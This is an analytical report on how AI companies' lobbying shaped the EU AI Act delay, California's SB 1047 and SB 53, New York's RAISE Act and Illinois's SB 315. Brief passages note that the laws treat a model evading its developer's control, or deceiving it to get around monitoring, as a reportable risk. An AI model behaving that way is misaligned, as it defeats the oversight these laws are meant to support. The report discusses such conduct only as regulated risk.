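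The open letter came before the proposal, but the idea of a delay was already circulating in the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had said in early June that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were not ready. The Commission had also begun a wider programme in February to simplify EU law, and its *Explanatory Memorandum* presents the Omnibus as part of that programme. The outcome also does not match the letter closely, since the delay was shorter than two years and the original proposal tied it to the standards.

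LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* attributes more influence to companies, based on a comparison of the Commission's proposals with the industry's lobbying positions. Dür found that this method tends to overstate influence, and it is particularly risky here because late standards gave officials their own reason to want a delay. The letter probably made a delay easier to defend as a response to European industry, but the missed deadlines would likely have forced one anyway. Lawmakers partly adopted the letter's request on high-risk systems, but its request on general-purpose models, which mattered most to Mistral, had no effect on the law.

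## Anthropic's letter and the amendments to California's SB 1047

The record for California's Senate Bill 1047 is much fuller than the one in Brussels, where companies made many of their requests in private and outsiders had to obtain the papers later. In July 2024, five months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, Anthropic sent the legislature a detailed list of the changes it wanted. Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Both houses passed the amended bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists eleven versions before the final one, so anyone can see which words changed and roughly when.

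### The bill in early summer 2024

According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations (the threshold in Biden's executive order) and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A company that fine-tuned another company's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would become responsible for the resulting model.

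Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk, and from 2028 they would also need a certificate from a third-party evaluator.

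The bill proposed a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee these rules. Developers would send it a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury. The Division would write safety guidance, accredit auditors and charge fees. From 2027 it could also change the compute threshold, though not the $100 million minimum.

California's Attorney General would enforce the bill in court. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent developing the model, excluding labour, and later ones up to 30%. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) and ask a judge to have the model deleted. Other sections would protect whistleblowers, make cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and require uniform prices for access to models and computing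 clusters.

Wiener said he wanted to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised Biden and other leaders (CalMatters, 2024). The bill also added penalties and a regulator.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) wrote on 23 July that it did not support SB 1047 in its current form but would if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. It approved of what it called the bill's "safety core", the requirements that frontier developers have a safety protocol, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It wanted to remove or narrow most of the rest of the bill.

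Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that if the company with the oldest such framework was still learning, a new state agency would probably require some of the wrong measures. It proposed letting developers decide what their safety protocols contained, but holding them partly liable if a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, even when someone else had misused the model.

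Anthropic thought AI developers should have a duty to look for uses of their systems such as planning a terrorist attack, and to take reasonable steps to prevent them. It admitted that this duty would be unusual, since a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer because a terrorist had used one of its laptops to plan an attack. Anthropic supported the duty because a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help with an attack.

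The weakness of this approach, which Anthropic called deterrence, is that a company becomes liable only after people have died, and it might be unable to pay for damage on that scale. Anthropic thought deterrence would appeal to sceptics because they could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but that choice would also put everyone else at risk.

The table compares Anthropic's requests with the bill's June text and with the final text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which includes some further amendments made on 22 August. Wiener also amended the bill on 3 July, so a few details of the June wording may have changed before Anthropic wrote its letter, but the letter shows that the disputed provisions were still in the bill.

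| Anthropic's request | Old wording | New wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to a missing or unused protocol, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties for violations whether or not they caused harm | Penalties only for harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Injunctions, including orders to delete a model | "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no mention of deletion | Partly adopted |
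| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | A Division inside that agency sets thresholds, writes guidance and accredits auditors | The agency updates thresholds, writes guidance and regulates auditors | Partly adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Certification "under penalty of perjury" | "A statement of compliance" | Adopted |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" as one factor | Adopted |
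| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Send a copy to the Division | Publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and keep the original while the model is in use and for five years after | Partly adopted |
| Demand less precision and reproducibility in tests | Identify "specific tests" before training | Identify "a testing procedure" before training and record the specific tests before release | Partly adopted |
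| Count a fine-tuned model as new only if the work cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Delete the section on uniform prices | A "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" | Deleted | Adopted |
| Limit whistleblower rules to developers' own employees, and to false statements or breaches of the protocol | Contractors must run their own reporting systems | Contractors' staff can use the developer's system, and the rules still cover them and any unreasonable risk | Partly adopted |
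| Delete the section on cloud customers' identity | Cloud companies must check and record who their large customers are | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | "Within 72 hours" | "Within 72 hours" | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all from the definition of critical harm, and exclude US military and intelligence operations | "Other grave harms to public safety and security" | Same phrase, and no such exclusion | Refused |

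The legislature weakened the bill's civil penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a developer that had no protocol, even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a court order against that developer but could not collect the main penalty unless the violation had caused harm or an imminent risk. The penalty also became smaller, because the final bill calculated it from the cost of computing power alone. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing power would pay at most $10 million for a first violation.

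The final bill let the Attorney General seek an injunction for any violation. A court could also grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, which might still include deletion. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

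The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" weakened the bill less than it may appear. The June text had already stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence cases, so courts know how to apply it.

Abolishing the Division also had a limited effect, because its three most important powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, and the board that would have supervised it stayed and grew from five members to nine. Some of the August amendments made the bill stricter. The agency's rules for auditors became binding, and the Attorney General could seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report. Developers had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, where previously they only had to send them to the state. The legislature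 therefore weakened the bill's enforcement and strengthened its transparency requirements, and Anthropic had asked for some of both kinds of change.

### Which changes came from Anthropic

Wiener said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", as quoted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). Legislators rarely credit a company so openly, but Wiener needed to persuade wavering legislators and the governor that he had listened to the industry. He also credited "many others", so Anthropic may not have been alone in asking for these changes.

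Several changes that companies welcomed came too early for Anthropic's letter to have caused them. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill would exempt developers from most of its duties only if they certified, before training a model, that it would not be dangerous. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22". The committee removed the exemption in June. It also limited the shutdown requirement to models that a developer controlled, which addressed open-source developers' fear of having to build an off switch into models that other people had already downloaded. Wiener accepted the amendments at the June hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

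Other August amendments fulfilled promises Wiener had made to the same committee. He had agreed to move CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, to the University of California, and to work out the structure of the board. He had also agreed to refine an exemption for harms that involved public information. The August text limited the exemption to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so it would not cover a model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers.

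One of these June promises makes Anthropic's influence harder to establish. Wiener had committed to "restructuring the enforcement scheme" with the Assembly's judiciary committee, so enforcement was going to change in some way whether or not Anthropic asked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not record what the new scheme would be or whether it would be weaker, so Anthropic may still have decided the direction of the change.

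Concern for open-source developers may also explain the fine-tuning threshold. Calvin presented it as protection for them, since people who make small changes to a free model would never have duties under the bill. The $10 million figure is in Anthropic's letter, but the legislature left out the letter's alternative of 10% of the original model's cost, which would have put the threshold at $50 million for a model that cost $500 million. Calvin attributed the removal of the uniform pricing requirement to feedback from start-ups and larger companies, and the removal of the Division to unnamed "stakeholders" who worried about overhead.

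Members of Congress were also pressing Wiener. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reports that Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, opposed the bill, as did the Stanford professors Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng after meeting Wiener. Lofgren argued, much as Anthropic did, that AI safety science was too young to support detailed legal requirements. But she and her colleagues wanted to stop the bill, and none of the August changes matches a specific request from them.

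The best evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the bill is the clause on reasonable care. The company asked that the quality of a developer's protocol be "a factor in determining whether the developer exercised 'reasonable care'". The final bill lists four considerations relevant "in determining whether the developer exercised reasonable care", and the first is the quality of the protocol. The June text had no similar provision, and the objections the committee quoted that month did not mention the idea. Much of the phrase is standard legal language, but using a company's own safety plan as evidence of its care is distinctive, and it was central to Anthropic's proposal. The amendment came 23 days after the letter.

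Anthropic very likely supplied that clause. It probably also contributed to the decision to abolish the Division, since it asked for the same agency to take over the thresholds. However, the Division was already part of that agency, which made it the obvious place to move the Division's work. The timing and Wiener's acknowledgement are good evidence that Anthropic influenced the narrower penalties, but the evidence against other explanations is weaker.

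### "Halfway between our suggested version and the original bill"

Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, after the bill had left the appropriations committee. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". That is a fair description, since the legislature adopted three of the 13 requests in the table, adopted seven in part and refused three.

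Anthropic now thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It expected compliance costs to be manageable. It valued the requirement that developers publish a protocol, because some still had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

Anthropic's remaining, more technical worry about enforcement was that the Government Operations Agency could use audits to turn its non-binding safety guidance into something close to a requirement. Developers would have to hire auditors each year to check compliance with every duty in the bill, including the duty of reasonable care, and the auditors would follow binding rules from the agency. Anthropic's best reading of the bill was that the guidance would not become binding in this way, but it found the text ambiguous.

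Amodei also complained that, until very late, the bill's proponents had paid too little attention to the burdens they were creating, and he thought this explained much of the opposition. He thought stricter, more detailed requirements like those for aircraft and cars might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in two or three years. He thought federal rules might in theory suit national security risks better, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

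Reporters treated the letter as an endorsement. CalMatters listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) noted that the company was backing revisions it had helped bring about. But Anthropic never wrote that it supported the bill and never asked Newsom to sign it, which was consistent with the condition in its July letter.

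### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted Congress to set the rules for frontier models because their most serious risks concern national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. He added that leaving California would achieve nothing, since the bill covered any company that did business there.

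Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that could refuse to license a model. SB 1047 did not require licences, as its supporters on the Assembly committee stressed. OpenAI could answer that it had asked for federal rules, not state ones. But Congress had passed none, and OpenAI did not propose a version of SB 1047 that it could accept.

Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it objected to being liable for what other people did with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against the bill. In August, one of its partners, Martin Casado, collected objections from academics, companies and financiers to rebut Wiener's claim that the opposition was narrow.

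xAI's Elon Musk was the best-known executive to support SB 1047. He said the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Yoshua Bengio and several former OpenAI employees also supported it.

The Senate passed a stricter version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition grew despite the amendments, although it might have grown more without them.

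In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small one might escape them even if it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

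None of these reasons concerned the provisions Anthropic had negotiated over. The company had accepted a threshold based on computing power and cost, and had asked that the state be able to raise it. Removing the Division or the perjury clause could not have met Newsom's objection that the bill regulated the wrong models. He may have had other reasons that he left out of the veto message, and he had heard from many opponents who cared a great deal about liability and enforcement.

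After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group whose report later shaped SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. SB 53 became law with the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents that Anthropic had sought unsuccessfully in 2024.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or help it?

Critics who wanted a strong law accused Anthropic of weakening SB 1047. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described the bill as having lost some of its force after the company's suggestions. Some AI safety advocates also complained that Anthropic had won large concessions and then given the bill only lukewarm support while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

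In December 2026, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws but now had to be judged by their actions. Amodei replied that month with a long post on X that covered several years of lobbying, beginning with SB 1047. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes a complete Chinese translation.

By his account, Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral towards it. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. The big companies disliked SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and he was fairly sure that the original version never had a chance of becoming law. He thought that advocates who followed the debate on social media had badly misjudged the bill's prospects.

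Amodei then spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He asked other companies about their concerns, read sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, and studied how laws had worked in other industries. He also read economic theory on regulatory capture and concluded that it was real in some industries but that critics mostly misapplied the idea to AI. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with Wiener and his staff. Anthropic's lawyers turned one of these structures into formal proposals, and Amodei wrote most of the July letter himself, although another employee signed it.

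Anthropic also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Amodei believes this nearly worked, but the companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He called Newsom to repeat the position in the August letter. He wrote that one investor made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. The attacks from safety advocates surprised him more. He thinks that by pushing too strong a bill in too partisan a way, the advocates helped create the coalition against AI regulation that dominated the next two years.

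Amodei's post adds that Wiener's office discussed Anthropic's ideas privately as well as reading them in a letter, which makes it more likely that the company shaped the amendments. Amodei was defending himself against the charge of doing too little, so he had a motive to emphasise his own role, and he wrote the post more than two years after the events. But Wiener's 2024 statement and the reasonable care clause both support this part of his account.

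Amodei's claim about the bill's chances is much harder to check. If the amendments were meant to make a large company neutral, they failed, because OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Musk supported the bill, but he did not say that the amendments had persuaded him. Newsom then vetoed it for reasons that the amendments did not address. Amodei is probably right that the original bill would also have been vetoed, since it had the same scope and even more determined opponents. That would mean Anthropic's requests did supporters little harm in the end, but it does not show that they improved the bill's chances.

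The critics' second complaint was that Anthropic did not firmly endorse the bill in August. Anthropic's own assessment that the remaining burdens were manageable would have justified an endorsement, and Newsom could have cited it if he wanted to sign. But it probably would not have changed his decision, because he objected to the bill's whole approach.

Other readers of Amodei's post were angry for the opposite reason. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, reported that the post had nearly 1.9 million views within about a day, and that much of the criticism came from people who asked why the head of a private AI company was designing laws for his own industry. They accused him of using regulation to hold back open-source competitors. SB 1047 offers limited support for that suspicion. Anthropic's version would have set a higher threshold for people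 who fine-tuned other companies' models and reduced the duties on every covered developer, including Meta. But it would also have required those developers to publish a protocol like the one Anthropic had already written, which would have cost Anthropic less than a rival that had none.

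## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. Much of what it requires resembles what the largest AI companies were already doing voluntarily. New York and Illinois then used SB 53 as a model. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with California's. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and added a yearly outside audit, which California's legislature had considered and dropped.

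### From company practice to legal duty

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing to prevent a catastrophe, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent one. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

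| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier company practice | Expert report for Newsom, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had published frameworks | Developers should be open about risks and how they reduce them |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Companies published "system cards" or "model cards", which varied in detail | The public should be able to see the results of tests done before release |
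| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Companies had promised the White House in 2023 to share information about risks | Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to |
| Do not punish certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks | No clear equivalent | Protection should cover dangers that break no existing law |

The first two duties closely follow company practice. SB 53 lets a developer meet the second duty by including the required information in "a system card or model card", the companies' own names for these documents. When Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. As examples, it cited its system cards and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

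Anthropic gave no example of an existing system for reporting incidents to a government. Company practice on whistleblowing had sometimes been the opposite of what the law now requires. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing staff risked losing their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

The expert report explains the choice of these four duties at least as well as company practice does. The Secure AI Project, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote a letter matching each duty to a passage in the report, and the California Legislature reprinted the letter in its analysis of the bill. The letter traces other details, such as some of the required contents of a safety framework, to a transparency index that Stanford researchers devised for AI companies. The report is not fully independent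 of the companies, though, because its authors studied what companies were doing and took comments from them.

### What SB 53 lost in the summer of 2025

The bill was at its strictest in mid-July, after the Assembly's privacy committee voted on 16 July to add yearly independent audits of whether developers were following their own safety frameworks. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

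According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the bill left the appropriations committee on 29 August, and the Assembly amended it on 2 and 5 September. The 5 September version became law. The table compares it with the July bill, including the privacy committee's additions.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final law | Who wanted a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Opponents of the bill, but none by name |
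| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Nobody on record |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it harms people or property | Reportable if it harms people | Nobody on record |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | AI companies and trade groups |
| Revenue above which the heavier duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | OpenAI wanted small firms exempted, but trade groups opposed a revenue test |
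| Updating who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Nobody on record |
| Risk assessments for models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Trade groups raised security concerns |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Trade groups called even $1 million excessive |
| Following federal rules instead | No such option | Possible for incident reporting | OpenAI asked for a broader version |

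In its September analysis, the California State Assembly presented nearly all of these changes as ways "to address opposition concerns", but it didn't match any change to the group that asked for it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

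Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in discussions about California's AI safety law, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. He added that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" and that Wiener had talked with TechNet. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The Senate Rules Committee later released letters to other committees but withheld any direct correspondence with Wiener's office under an exemption in the state's open-records law.

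The best evidence on a single change concerns whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the business harm that could result from protecting too many insiders (quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Gandhi was defending the compromise, but as a supporter of the bill he had little reason to invent pressure from its opponents. The trade groups also argued in writing that existing whistleblower law was enough.

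The evidence on audits is more indirect. The expert report had recommended independent evaluation, so its advice can't explain why the legislature removed the audit clause. Newsom's office, rather than the companies, could plausibly have prompted the removal, since it was in the talks and he had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that enforcement would now depend more on "trust" than on "verify", because the state would rely on whistleblowers and the companies' own incident reports.

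Nobody has taken credit for narrowing the definition of an incident. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of their model weights. The final law covers only theft "that results in death or bodily injury". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because someone who fully controls a model can train away its safeguards. In their September letter, the trade groups complained that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident, but the parts the committee printed contain no request for an injury requirement.

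The higher revenue threshold doesn't fit the committee's explanation well. The three trade groups objected to judging developers by size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build a dangerous model. They quoted the expert report, which had cautioned against such thresholds for the same reason. The higher threshold mainly benefited smaller developers, and the privacy committee had already added the $100 million threshold in July to protect start-ups.

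### What the frontier developers said

Anthropic was the only large AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. It endorsed the bill three days after the last amendment, so the endorsement cannot have changed the wording, though Anthropic's earlier technical assistance could have. Anthropic also publicly asked for stronger provisions that would require developers to give more detail about their tests and let regulators update the rules. The September amendments had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on both points.

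OpenAI did not take a formal position on the bill. On 11 August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom without naming it. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the code and had committed to testing with CAISI, so the proposal would have excused it from separate state duties almost at once.

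The final law contains a much smaller version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow those rules instead, but breaking them also violates state law. The EU code and agreements with agencies don't qualify. The clause appeared after Lehane's letter, and the July analysis's account of incident reporting includes nothing like it. But state legislators often plan for future federal rules, and no official credited OpenAI. By the definitions used here, the request was partly adopted, but the evidence that it caused the change is weak.

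Google took no public position, and Meta focused on a political fund to fight state AI rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. They may have left the argument to trade groups, whose letters do not show what each member wanted.

### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill, which was stricter than California's. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk, and it required them to report an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt.

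Hochul then took six months to decide on the bill. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying campaign for a veto. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The trade group Tech:NYC also lobbied against the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. OpenAI instead asked Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, as did Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

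Hochul signed the bill on 19 December and asked in her signing memo for "certain clarifications". The amendment that the sponsors introduced in January 2026 was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it would replace. The San Francisco Public Press compared the texts and found that the provisions New York had taken from California were about 95% identical to the original. Twelve copied lines changed the rule on incidents.

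| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Incidents that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly incidents that have caused harm | Mostly incidents that have caused harm |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Test for coverage, besides computing power | Cost of training | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
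| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Releasing a model that poses too great a risk | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |

The sponsors kept their 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applied to far fewer events. The June text had required developers to report a "safety incident". The amendment changed this to a "critical safety incident" and adopted California's definition, so a developer whose model weights were stolen would have to tell New York only if the theft led to death or injury. Gounardes's spokesman said the senator's team had written the original clause on theft to close a loophole, because they saw any such theft as a warning sign serious enough to report.

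The Public Press describes both laws as recording disasters after they happen, which is largely right, but each also requires one kind of early report. A developer must report that its model deceived it to get around monitoring, even if no harm has occurred, when the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that a first version of RAISE required third-party evaluation and protected whistleblowers, and that the final text does neither. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the third-party audit clause to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

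The link between lobbying and wording is stronger in New York than in California. OpenAI and Leading the Future asked Hochul to match SB 53, and her office then proposed SB 53's text. Gounardes said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. He also confirmed that the governor's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. His account doesn't establish why Hochul wanted that text. She had blocked earlier bills to restrict AI, so she may have preferred a lighter law anyway, and copying another state's statute is an easy way to get one. OpenAI got most of what it requested, though the firms that wanted a veto did not get one. The lobbying probably strengthened a preference that Hochul already had.

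### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definitions and thresholds as closely following SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Illinois uses California's deadlines for reporting incidents and New York's penalties. The act also has stronger rules on how companies must handle internal warnings from staff, and it stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

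The main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The auditors must write a report identifying any failures, and can face penalties if they don't do their job. CSIS worries that this could discourage small research groups from offering evaluations.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). According to the NYU centre, the rest of the technology lobby fiercely opposed the bill.

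No public evidence shows that either company asked for the audit clause, so their support shows only that they could accept it. Their reasons may have differed from those of 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and even the Trump administration had briefly considered reviewing such models before release. A company that expected regulation might well have preferred a third state law in the same format to one in a new format.

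SB 315 was not yet in force in early December 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Do only modest bills pass?

CSIS compared these three laws with SB 1047, two pending state bills, the EU's code of practice and two sets of industry proposals. It concluded that the most demanding state bills had failed to gain traction, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

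The outcomes broadly fit the idea that modest bills pass more easily, but there are few of them. When the comparison ended in June 2026, SB 1047 was the only one of the six state bills that had failed. Michigan's bill, which requires outside audits, was still pending, and so was a modest Massachusetts bill that closely resembles SB 53.

The three successes are not independent, because New York copied California and Illinois followed both. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", in which one state's settled text becomes the easiest for the next state to adopt. If so, the negotiations in Sacramento in the summer of 2025 largely decided what all three laws would contain. RAISE became modest only after it had passed, so counting it as a modest bill that passed is also misleading.

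The California and New York legislatures passed strong bills, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, by large majorities or with broad support. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act. The CSIS finding therefore describes what governors have been willing to sign more accurately than what legislatures have been willing to pass. For a company, persuading one governor can matter more than persuading dozens of legislators, and in New York the talks with the governor took place in private.

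Illinois is the clearest exception because its audit duty goes beyond what companies had promised in their safety frameworks. Opposition had helped remove similar clauses in two other states. But the auditors check only whether a developer keeps its own promises, not whether those promises are adequate. None of the three laws lets a state block a model or require a shutdown mechanism.

The other half of the finding, that the successful laws mirror industry practice, is true of safety frameworks and system cards. It is less true of incident reporting, which is common in the state bills but less common in the industry's own proposals.

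### What changes when a promise becomes law

A company that broke a voluntary safety promise risked bad publicity. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident. The same penalty applies to materially false statements about its risks, unless the developer acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are small for companies with billions in revenue. They punish breaches of the law's disclosure and compliance rules, not the resulting harm, so the Public Press misread the law when it divided the maximum by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. Victims can still sue under other laws.

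SB 53 also slightly limits a company's freedom to withdraw a promise. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, even to weaken a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must always have a framework that covers ten listed subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of third-party evaluators, but the law does not set a minimum standard for any of them.

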